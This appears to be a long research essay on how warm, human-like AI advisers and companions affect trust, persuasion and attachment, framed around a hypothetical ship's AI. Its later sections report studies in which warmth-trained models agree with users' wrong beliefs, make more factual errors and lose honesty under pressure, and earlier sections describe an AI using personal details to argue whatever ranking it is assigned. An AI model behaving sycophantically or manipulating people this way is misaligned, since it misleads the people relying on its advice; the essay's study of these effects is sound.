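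The neutral assistant that ignored people's backgrounds weakened their confidence in the experts most, contrary to the popular worry that a human-like manner makes an assistant more persuasive. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell about 7 points less when the assistant was only warmer or only took people's backgrounds into account. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues offer some untested explanations, such as that emojis make an adviser look less competent and that praise makes people suspect it of trying to persuade them.

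They describe the switching as deference to an AI over experts. Their experiment can't establish that, because nobody heard the same counter-arguments from a person or read them in print. The experts also had no chance to reply to the assistant. Many people might change their minds about an unfamiliar budget after hearing the other side from anyone.

The questionnaire measured trust in the assistant's competence separately from emotional trust, and only trust in its competence predicted whether people followed its advice. But the researchers asked about trust after the decision, so some participants may have called the assistant competent because they had just sided with it. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more, which is another reason not to treat stated trust as a measure of reliance.

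In both experiments people also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.8 and 4.5 on scales that ran to 7. The researchers were therefore comparing a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. A ship's AI that displayed only fault codes might affect the captain differently from either chatbot.

### Arguments fitted to the person

An AI companion learns about the person it talks to. After some months, the ship's AI could explain its advice in terms of the captain's own life, and this might persuade her even if the AI's friendliness did not.

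Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested such tailoring on 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen real companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order, and had removed the companies' names. An AI then argued for its own ranking in a conversation of up to ten minutes, and participants ranked the companies again.

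For half the participants, the AI matched its tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length to their personality. Independently of this, it connected its arguments to the circumstances and values of half of all participants, including their age, job, income and household. Everyone received the same evidence about the companies.

Of those who heard arguments tied to their own lives, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the rest, and their rankings moved closer to the AI's. Matching the style to the person had a smaller apparent effect, 53% compared with 41%, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes. Participants who heard the personal arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as detectably more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable.

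The researchers assigned the AI's order of companies in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, and the AI used details of each client's life to support whichever order it was given. A good human adviser would instead choose the order to suit the client, since someone near retirement may have reason to prefer a different company from someone of thirty.

The ship's AI could do the same with the bearing. It could tell the captain that she has always put her crew's rest first, so she should keep the engine running and spare them a night of heavy work. It could also argue for opening the engine at once by telling her that she has always put their safety first, and neither argument would give her any information about the bearing.

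References to people's backgrounds had no such effect on decisions about the flood barrier, possibly because they weren't relevant to the decision. Explaining flood risk through someone's hobby makes an answer longer without adding a reason to reject the budget, whereas income and plans for the future bear on an investment, or at least seem to. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways, including country, topic and the participants' experience.

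The stock-ranking result is also not good evidence that a human-like manner produces reliance. In one version, the AI used a flat tone and plain statements but still mentioned the participant's job and income. The use of personal knowledge seems to have swayed people, and a machine can use such knowledge without seeming at all like a person, as a form letter does.

### Faces, names and voices

Some earlier experiments used simpler cues. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 Americans consult a simulated language model. Some only read its answers while others also heard them spoken, and the system called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its information as more accurate. Using "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings on only one topic. These results are all ratings, so they show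 that a voice can make information seem more accurate, but not that people act on it.

The idea is plausible and is a reason to take the voice of the ship's AI seriously, but a later, more elaborate experiment shows how easily a weak effect of design can look like a strong one. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) describes how 1,256 people, nearly all from the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The experiment used all eight combinations of picture (a man's photograph or a computer), name (David or a code such as "bot#156") and writing style (friendly or machine-like).

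After receiving a recommendation, participants rated the chatbot's human-likeness, their trust in it and the risk of following its advice. Nobody invested anything, and the researchers did not test whether it mattered if the advice was right or wrong.

The friendly writing slightly raised the chatbot's average rating for seeming human, from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 7. The photograph had a smaller effect and the name had none. None of the features detectably changed trust. However, participants who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust based on its competence and 0.59 for trust based on warmth and care.

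Reani and colleagues infer that the design works by making the chatbot seem human, which raises trust and so lowers perceived risk. That is possible, but the second half of the argument, about trust and risk, rests on correlations. People who liked the recommendation may have rated the chatbot generously on everything.

The lack of a direct effect doesn't refute their account either, because the design changed the impression so little. Even if the correlations were entirely causal, making the writing friendlier would raise trust in the chatbot's competence by about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, and trust based on warmth by about 0.12. Effects that small could easily go undetected even with 1,256 people, and they would make little difference to a captain.

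Unexpectedly, people who said they knew a lot about finance tended to see the chatbot's recommendation as riskier if they found the chatbot human-like. If that carried over to ships, a chatty manner could make an experienced captain suspicious of advice about navigation, where she is the expert, but still reassure her about a mechanical bearing. Engineers might react the other way round.

### Trust after a mistake

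A human-like manner could matter more after some advice turns out to be wrong than when people first receive it. De Visser and colleagues examined this in *Almost human* (2016), before today's conversational AI existed. People received advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust broke down more slowly when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers called trust resilience. The difference was larger when people were more uncertain, and it mostly disappeared when all the advisers tried to repair trust as a person would.

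Resilient trust could counter algorithm aversion by keeping people from rejecting good advice after one error. This is useful when an adviser is nearly always right, but harmful when a mistake is the first sign that something has changed.

Suppose the AI's diagnoses are normally right nine times in ten, but only half the time if a sensor is loose. The captain thinks there is a 5% chance that the sensor is loose. A wrong diagnosis is five times as likely with a loose sensor, so after the engineers find one wrong diagnosis, she should raise her estimate to about 21%. If the next diagnosis is also wrong, she should raise it to about 57% and have someone inspect the sensor. But if she disregards the first mistake because the AI apologised gracefully, her estimate after the second will be only about 21%.

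It is less clear whether people forgive a modern chatbot in this way. In the six-question quiz, a wrong first answer did not detectably reduce agreement with the chatbot, but many people wouldn't have known it was wrong. The flood-barrier and stock-ranking tasks had no wrong answers to discover. If engineers opened an engine, the captain would have much clearer evidence of a mistake than any of these participants had.

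### Why the results conflict

"Human-like" covers several qualities that may have opposite effects on whether people follow advice. An AI can seem human because it seems able, as when it remembers last week's temperature readings and asks a sensible question, or because it seems to feel, as when it sends a smiling face. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw ability in the AI took more of its advice, and people who saw feeling took slightly less. In the flood-barrier experiment, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted decisions. An experimenter who changes a chatbot's whole manner at once may strengthen one impression and weaken the other, and the net effect will depend on how much each changes.

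The effect may also depend on the kind of advice. Questions about population figures and flood budgets call for knowledge rather than feelings. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion could matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. The captain asks the AI for both kinds of advice. Her sense that it feels something might lead her to follow its advice about the second engineer without affecting whether she follows its advice about the bearing. No participant in these experiments got both kinds of advice from the same system.

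Then there is the difference between ratings and behaviour, which the table sets out.

| Study | What differed | Could the advice be wrong? | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | People's own beliefs about ChatGPT's consciousness | Yes, 38% of it was | More general trust | Took no more advice |
| Yazan and colleagues, quiz | Warmth | Yes, half of it was | Found the chatbot warmer | Agreed more when it was wrong, but checked as often |
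| Yazan and colleagues, flood barrier | Warmth and references to background | No correct answer | No detectable change in trust | No detectable change in decisions |
| Rahman and colleagues | Personality-matched style | No correct answer | No detectable change in trust | No reliable change in rankings |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments tied to the person's life | No correct answer | No detectable change in trust | More changed their ranking |
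| Reani and colleagues | Photograph, name and writing style | Not tested | No detectable direct change in trust | Not measured |

Some of the gap probably comes from the questionnaires. People who tend to choose high numbers will rate a chatbot highly for both consciousness and trust, which produces a correlation even if neither affects the other. That habit doesn't affect decisions about Colombia and Germany. People can also say they trust a friendly machine without giving anything up, but they have to give up their own answer to follow its advice.

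Stated trust can overstate or understate an AI's influence on behaviour. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study by Kulms and Kopp (2019) in which a human-like agent affected stated trust more than trusting behaviour, and behaviour depended more on how accurate the advice was. In the stock-ranking experiment, people's decisions changed but their opinions of the AI did not. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would overestimate the effect of a friendly manner and might miss the effect of personal arguments.

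All the studies in the table are a poor guide to a long voyage because people met the adviser only once. Half the participants in the flood-barrier experiment finished everything, including the questionnaires, in about 12 minutes, and the conversations about stocks ended after ten minutes. A warm greeting from a stranger may do little, or even arouse suspicion, but the same greeting may affect a captain differently when it comes from an AI that has listened to her every evening for four months. She would also have more to lose by doubting its advice about the engine, because she means to talk to it that night.

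## How a conversational partner becomes a companion

The captain wasn't looking for a friend when she joined the ship. One evening in the first week, she asks the AI for a fuel figure and adds that the second engineer has been impossible all day. It gives her the figure and a sympathetic sentence. Four months later, she says good night to it. Most experiments on AI with a human-like manner end after something like that first exchange, so they can't show what happens in the months between.

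### From a first confidence to a habit

In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed that intimacy grows through a repeated exchange in which one person reveals something about themselves and the other responds. If the response makes the first person feel understood, valued and cared for, they find it easier to reveal more. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies this model and other research on human relationships to chatbots. In this model, closeness depends on how the response seems to the person who confided, so a chatbot can start the process even if it understands nothing.

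Suppose the captain admits she was too harsh with the engineer, and the AI replies that she sounds more worried about the engine than angry with him. The guess is good, and she feels understood. She took a small risk and nothing bad came of it, so the next night she tells it more. A week later it asks whether the engineer has come round. By the second month she talks to it after every evening watch, and when a fault takes it offline for a night, she realises she had been saving something to tell it.

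The remembered detail may impress her more than it should. A busy first officer who remembers the quarrel must have been paying attention to her, whereas an AI with a memory feature can store the quarrel as a line of text and retrieve it with no effort. It is unclear, though, how much a companion's memory matters. Smith and colleagues describe Replika users complaining online that they had to keep reminding their companions of basic facts, including their own names. But Dogruel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 Replika users and found that such lapses did little to hinder the relationships. The relationships developed in stages much like those between people and deepened as users disclosed more, although the users didn't expect the chatbot to give anything in return.

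*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 adults who already used AI for emotional support at least once a week. They wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations over two weeks, then gave interviews. All 24 valued the convenience, and one wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". They trusted the AI partly because it felt familiar, as its replies drew on what they had told it about themselves. The researchers also thought that the AI's uniformly personal, positive and persuasive language discouraged people from remembering that it was a machine. A study of 24 volunteers can suggest how trust grows but not how often it does, and this one covered trust in AI for emotional support rather than technical advice.

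Few people set out to make an assistant their companion. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, writes that many users of general-purpose chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, sometimes without intending to. They may not notice afterwards either. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which the conversation logs of 92.9% of participants contained companionship-style behaviour, while only 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. The gap depends partly on how broadly the researchers defined that behaviour, but surveys that ask people whether they use AI for company may still miss many who do.

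Companies that sell companions have reason to encourage the habit. According to Smith and colleagues, Microsoft judges its chatbot XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns in each session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. A shipowner has no such reason to encourage long conversations, but may buy a model that its developer trained for customers ashore.

### Liking, attachment and dependence

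If the captain merely likes the AI, she enjoys its conversation but could happily spend the evening with a book. A parasocial bond is a stronger feeling for someone who can't return it, such as a film star or a character in a novel. Smith and colleagues point out that chatbots, unlike film stars, answer. A chatbot can talk to someone often, about many things, for years, and can change how that person feels and behaves. The user, in turn, changes little about the chatbot except its next replies. The captain's AI also needs nothing from her, so she never has to give way to it or make sacrifices for it, as she would for a friend.

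Dependence is about how well she manages without the AI. She relies on it for navigation, as she relies on the rudder, but emotional dependence would mean needing it to cope with distress and finding it hard to stop. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes this from affection, which may just make someone want to return to a conversation. Talking to the AI for half an hour every evening is consistent with either.

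Attachment has a narrower meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. Mary Ainsworth, who developed attachment theory with John Bowlby, set out conditions for it in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989). The first five conditions in the table describe any affectional bond, including a parent's bond with a baby. Attachment also requires the last, looking to the other person for security, which parents don't normally do with babies.

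| Condition | How the captain might seem to meet it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The bond lasts | She still talks to the AI every evening in the fourth month | Nobody else aboard can hear her doubts |
| It is with one individual whom no other can replace | She would refuse an equally capable AI | She would have to teach a new one about the ship |
| It matters emotionally | A curt reply spoils her evening | She is tired and the day has gone badly |
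| She wants to be near | She opens a conversation with nothing to ask | Habit |
| Separation distresses her | She is miserable while it is offline | She has also lost her navigation adviser |
| She seeks security and comfort in it | When the engine stops in a storm, she goes to it at once | It has the engine readings |

The last row shows why her case is hard to judge. People seek an attachment figure most strongly when they feel threatened, but almost any threat to the ship also gives her a practical reason to consult the AI. A better test would be a threat the AI has no special information about, such as news that her father is seriously ill. If she goes to the AI first for comfort and feels steadier afterwards, she comes close to meeting the condition. If she goes to it only about engines, it is a useful adviser but she isn't attached to it.

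Bowlby also thought that people see an attachment figure as better able to cope with the world than they are. A soft toy doesn't fit that description, but an AI that can interpret a thousand sensor readings might, so its competence as an adviser could help to make it a companion.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone is attached to an AI in this strict sense. *Human-AI attachment* describes scholars who insist on the classic tests, which require an attachment figure to be a safe haven that gives comfort in distress and a secure base from which someone can explore with confidence. The paper also says that some AI applications, including Replika, have produced behaviour similar to human attachment. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, presents the work of Julian De Freitas, who argues that AI companions meet four markers of attachment.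 Replika users rated their companions as very close, but users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The captain's AI is more like the general assistant.

A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies reached a more cautious conclusion. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but found that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also found that people's involvement varies widely. Some people may be attached, but researchers can't infer this from fondness or frequent use.

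Similar behaviour can have other causes. *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems* (2026) offers alternative explanations, including some from research on thinking and learning. A learning explanation would be that the captain returns because the AI's soothing replies have rewarded her each time. That could explain the habit even if the AI has no special place in her sense of safety.

Research on AI addiction also has problems of definition. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that five of eight studies of emotional dependence on AI used addiction frameworks even though they were examining something more like attachment. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Some people do report harm. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*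 (2026) describes patterns of use that disrupt daily life, and links them partly to design and to chatbots' ability to grant almost any request immediately. Someone can need help to cut back even if "addiction" turns out to be the wrong word.

### What GPT-4o's users missed

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some in the language of grief, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

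The first withdrawal of GPT-4o helps to show what people were attached to, because little else changed. Users kept the same app under the same name, with their accounts and past conversations. Anyone attached to ChatGPT as a product, or to the record of what they had confided, lost very little. The people who grieved were more likely missing the way GPT-4o responded to them, or something they believed lay behind its responses.

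Their bond with GPT-4o doesn't fit Ainsworth's condition that the bond be with a particular individual. OpenAI ran the model for millions of people at once, and a user's next reply could come from a different copy on a different computer. The users who welcomed it back had regained a way of responding rather than a particular individual. They could answer that this describes the machinery, and that in their experience the same companion left and came back. Ainsworth wrote about bonds between people, so she didn't have to choose between the two descriptions.

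Some of the protesters probably had no emotional attachment to the model. They may have objected because it suited their writing or because they lost it without warning. Angry posts also don't show what share of users felt bereaved.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, notes that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that lasting distress may depend on how inflexibly someone needs one particular AI to continue unchanged, as well as on how much they depend on AI in general.

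Affection for an AI can lead to under-reliance as well as over-reliance. An update to the ship's AI could make it better at diagnosing bearing faults but stiffer in conversation. If the captain has grown attached to the old manner, she may put off installing the update or doubt the new version's advice, even though its diagnoses are better.

### What weeks of conversation change

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, tested whether friendly talk changes how people see AI. They asked 52 people at a university in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes an evening over five days. The same people kept a journal for another five days. Roughly half chatted first, and everyone completed a questionnaire after each week.

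| Average rating | Scale | After chatting | After journaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy of the technology | 0 to 100 | 67.8 | 51.6 |
| How alive AI seems | 1 to 5 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| How human-like AI seems | 1 to 5 | 3.20 | 2.98 |
| Trust in AI | 1 to 5 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Dependence on generative AI | 1 to 5 | 2.66 | 2.61 |
| Self-esteem | 1 to 4 | 2.63 | 2.72 |

The differences in empathy, seeming alive and self-esteem were statistically significant, though only narrowly for the last two. Trust was almost the same in both weeks, and the data were five to six times more likely if chatting had no effect on trust than if it had one. This counts against the idea that people who feel understood by an AI soon trust it more.

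Empathy ratings were higher after chatting than after journaling, but the researchers took no measurements before the experiment, so the ratings may not have risen from where they started. The trust questions were about AI in general, including whether it is correct all the time, so the captain could come to trust her own ship's AI more during the voyage and still give the same answers as before. For people who chatted first, some of the effect may have lasted into the journaling week, which would make the differences look smaller.

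In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire to connect socially saw the chatbot as more human-like, but lonelier people did not. Those who saw it as more human-like also reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with family and friends. This link could have other causes, because the trial did not randomize how human-like people thought the chatbot was.

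The largest of the three trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

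On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But people largely chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

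At equal amounts of use, people assigned to type became slightly more dependent than people assigned to hear a voice, and they also disclosed more about themselves. People assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those with a free choice. Among heavier users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. A captain who talks about bearings and weather but not home may therefore still become dependent, though a four-week study of people ashore is weak support for advice about a voyage.

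### Loneliness, and what a companion can give

In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions or similar chatbots. They proposed that a companion that meets someone's needs for connection, freedom and competence is harder to give up, especially for a lonely person. Someone with friends can treat the companion as an extra, but a lonely person may have nothing else to meet those needs.

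People who saw their AI as more human-like reported more dependence on it, as did people whose needs it satisfied. Together, perceived human-likeness and need satisfaction explained about 39% of the variation in dependence scores. The link between human-likeness and dependence may come partly from overlap in the questionnaire, because the dependence measure included feeling understood by the AI and the human-likeness measure also included questions about understanding.

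Each participant answered only once, so the survey can't show whether lonely people become dependent, dependent people withdraw from others, or something else causes both. Liu and colleagues recruited people through online communities for companion users, and only 3.6% of them mainly used the AI for study, work or information, so the survey provides little evidence about people who start with an adviser.

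The same doubt about cause and effect applies to a *Nature Human Behaviour* study described in *Social Junk Food* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles. The users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, particularly if they had few people to talk to. Yutong Zhang, who led the research, compared AI companionship to a snack, or even junk food. The blog takes the result to mean that confiding in an AI lowers well-being. But the same pattern could appear even if the conversations helped a little, because unhappy people have more to confide and people without friends have nobody else to tell.

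The evidence that AI companions can help for a short time is better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found in an experiment that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* describes studies in which longer-term users with emotional attachments to their companions reported less loneliness and better well-being, though these findings too are only correlations. *Human 2.0?* describes research on Replika in which users said it eased loneliness and was always available, but also that it tended to agree with them and could become addictive.

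The captain could benefit considerably from a companion. She can express a worry at three in the morning without waking anyone or starting a rumour, and she may be calmer and more patient with the engineer the next day. If isolation would otherwise wear her down, the companion could even improve her judgement on the bridge, although none of these studies measured that. A private journal might give her some of the same relief. In the trial by Ho and colleagues, chatting and journaling led to similar results for loneliness, stress and sleep, and self-esteem was slightly higher after journaling. The trial had only 52 people, so it could have missed modest differences.

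### Whether affection carries over into practical advice

People are often fond of friends whose driving they don't trust. The captain could enjoy the AI's company every evening and still send an engineer to check the bearing by hand. But her affection could lead her to rely on the AI more. She might assume that because it understands people well, it must also understand engines. She might feel disloyal for doubting it. Or she might spend more time with it, and so hear its opinion on a decision before anyone else's.

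*The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, a paper on AI for learning, argues that attachment can come before trust. On this view, people bond with a chatbot through conversation before they have assessed its reliability, and the bond then makes them more willing to rely on its recommendations. This is plausible for the captain, who has had four months of pleasant evenings but only four diagnoses that the engineers have tested.

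The studies on this question mostly measure attitudes. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted ChatGPT more at the end of the month were also more emotionally dependent on it. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it can't show which came first. Ho and colleagues varied friendly talk in an experiment and found no rise in trust. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, frequent users of companion apps took less of ChatGPT's advice about populations, although that advice didn't come from their own companions.

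Smith and colleagues cite research in which some Replika users, answering open-ended questions, said they had changed their habits on their chatbot's advice. Unlike a fault diagnosis, a habit such as going to bed earlier is something users can judge for themselves. Lindahl raises the possibility that emotional attachment makes people more susceptible to harmful suggestions. The Carnegie Mellon researchers she describes are examining court documents from cases of alleged harm. These documents can show in detail how someone came to follow a chatbot's suggestions, but not how many equally attached people ignored them.

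One reason for the lack of evidence is that different researchers study the two halves of the question. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, sorted 119 articles by topic, placing 36 under emotional dependence and related bonds and 15 under overreliance on chatbots for thinking. They observe that fields in this area have developed partly separate terms and methods.

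None of the studies described here let people grow fond of an adviser and then measured how often they followed its wrong advice. A trial could do this by randomly assigning people to use one of two versions of the same AI for a month, one that only diagnoses faults and one that also chats in the evening. At the end, both groups would get identical diagnoses, some of them wrong. If each person got one wrong diagnosis, and companionship raised the share of people who followed it from 40% to 50%, the trial would need almost 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fang and colleagues recruited more people than both groups would need combined, so the experiment is feasible.

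The claim that affection makes people follow practical advice is plausible but so far has little direct support. The five-day trial by Ho and colleagues makes a large, rapid effect on general trust less likely, but it was too short to rule out a slow one.

### Isolation in command

The people in these trials were not much like a captain at sea. In the study by Fang and colleagues, more than half were married or in a relationship, and about half had full-time jobs. They used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four-week trial. If the captain talks to her AI for half an hour every evening, she will have spent about 60 hours with it after four months. Only the heaviest user in the trial, at nearly 28 minutes a day, came close to her daily use.

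Another comparison is the isolated crew of the Mars-500 experiment, which ended in 2011. Six men lived in a sealed habitat in Moscow for 520 days to simulate a trip to Mars and back. In a 2014 study of the crew's psychology, Basner and colleagues found large differences between the men. One reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, while two showed no disturbance or distress throughout, so isolation may not make every captain desperate for company. The crew also reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as conflicts with one another. If a ship's crew reacted in the same way, the captain might come to see the AI as part of the crew and the owners' office as an outsider, and be more likely to believe the AI when the two disagreed. Mars-500 can't confirm this, because the men had no AI companion of this kind.

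Her isolation also differs from theirs because it comes partly from her rank. Liu and colleagues define loneliness as a gap between the connection someone wants and the connection they have. The captain eats with her officers every day but may still have nobody she can admit her doubts to. A larger crew would not help. An AI might, since it has no rank and can't be promoted, although she still needs to know who reads the conversations.

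Researchers worry that an AI companion will take the place of friends for people ashore. At sea, it could replace the first officer and the surgeon, who are the people most likely to tell her that she or the AI is wrong. Before she had the AI, she might eventually have overcome her pride and told the first officer that the vibration worried her, and he might have suggested opening the engine. If she now tells the AI instead and feels better, he never hears about it. She can lose his second opinion this way even if she trusts the AI no more than she did when she sailed.

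## Warmth and agreement in the adviser

The captain could lose the first officer's opinion and still be well advised if the AI told her when she was wrong. The experiments on friendly manner couldn't test whether it would, because the researchers had the warm and plain chatbots give the same answers. In a real system, training an AI to be pleasant may also change what it tells her.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions, by signalling that the model is trustworthy, friendly and sociable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view when that view is wrong. An AI can have either trait without the other. One that tells the captain, "I know how tired you all are, and I'm sorry, but this bearing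 won't last to port," is warm but contradicts her, while one that answers "Assessment confirmed" to any plan she proposes is cold and sycophantic.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train conversational models using people's ratings of answers, which stand in for what the developers want, such as accuracy. But people can like an answer for other reasons. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people prefer information that supports what they already believe. If raters reward answers for agreeing with them, the model learns to agree, although nobody intended this.

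Suppose a user writes that a bearing looks fine, and the model drafts one answer that agrees and another that explains why the user is mistaken. A rater who can't inspect the bearing can judge only how the answers read. Even if raters choose the agreeable answer only 55% of the time, training on thousands of such ratings can push the model towards agreement.

Excessive agreement can be obvious to users. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that changes to a chatbot's personality can affect more than its tone.

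### Five models trained to be warmer

To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models, all from 2024, ranged from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o.

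The researchers asked the original and the warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers that could be marked right or wrong. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question, and the gap was largest in medicine, at 8.6 percentage points. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

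The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

On average, anger, happiness and closeness made no reliable difference to the gap. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average for plain questions, so quoting it as the typical effect of warmth would be misleading.

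Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate warmth with evasiveness from human writing. People often soften bad news or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm language and evasive content tend to occur together in training text. Training a model to produce more of one may also make it produce more of the other.

The researchers acknowledge that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. They would be common on the ship, where the captain might say in one sentence that she is miserable and that she thinks the bearing will hold. But the experiment asked about general knowledge and medicine rather than engine faults, and it added only a remark or two to each question rather than months of conversation.

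### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

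The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported this check for only two models. The published version added GPT-4o, with a similar result. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

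Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison with cold models isn't enough. Using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, they trained one version of each of three small models on warm replies and another on the original replies. The models trained on the original replies often got worse too. Llama's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. On trivia, training on warm replies hurt two of the models more than training on the original replies did, and hurt the third less. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the mismatch between long, casual conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

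Their result is a good reason to doubt that warmth alone explains the errors in small models, but it doesn't explain why the larger models in the Oxford experiment got worse after warm training and not after cold training. Cold replies may have taught those models to answer directly, which could have offset some damage from the training itself. Training large models on warm, cold and unaltered versions of the same conversations would test this, but neither team did all three.

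### Training warmth and accuracy together

Even if warmth usually makes a model less accurate, developers may be able to prevent this. A good doctor can be kind while giving an unwelcome diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of people doing this, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but leave open whether either would work.

Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 training examples on subjects that matched their tests and wrote two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout, while the other was direct on mathematics and logic, firm when the user was wrong, professional on medicine and warm only for emotional support. After training on the uniformly warm set, Llama scored slightly higher for empathy, and its scores on misconceptions, trivia and medical knowledge did not change.

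This shows that a model can become warmer without getting more of those questions wrong, although training on similar questions may have hidden some of the loss in accuracy. The uniformly warm versions did worse on a test of whether models, under pressure, contradict what they otherwise say is true. Llama's honesty score fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth and to 42% with the varied tone. The uniformly warm version was also less honest than the varied one in the other two models. In a preliminary experiment with another small model, rewarding empathy directly also weakened factual recall and honesty.

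Changing the tone did little to reduce sycophancy. With the varied replies, Llama avoided agreeing with the user in only 9.6% of test cases, up from 3.7%.

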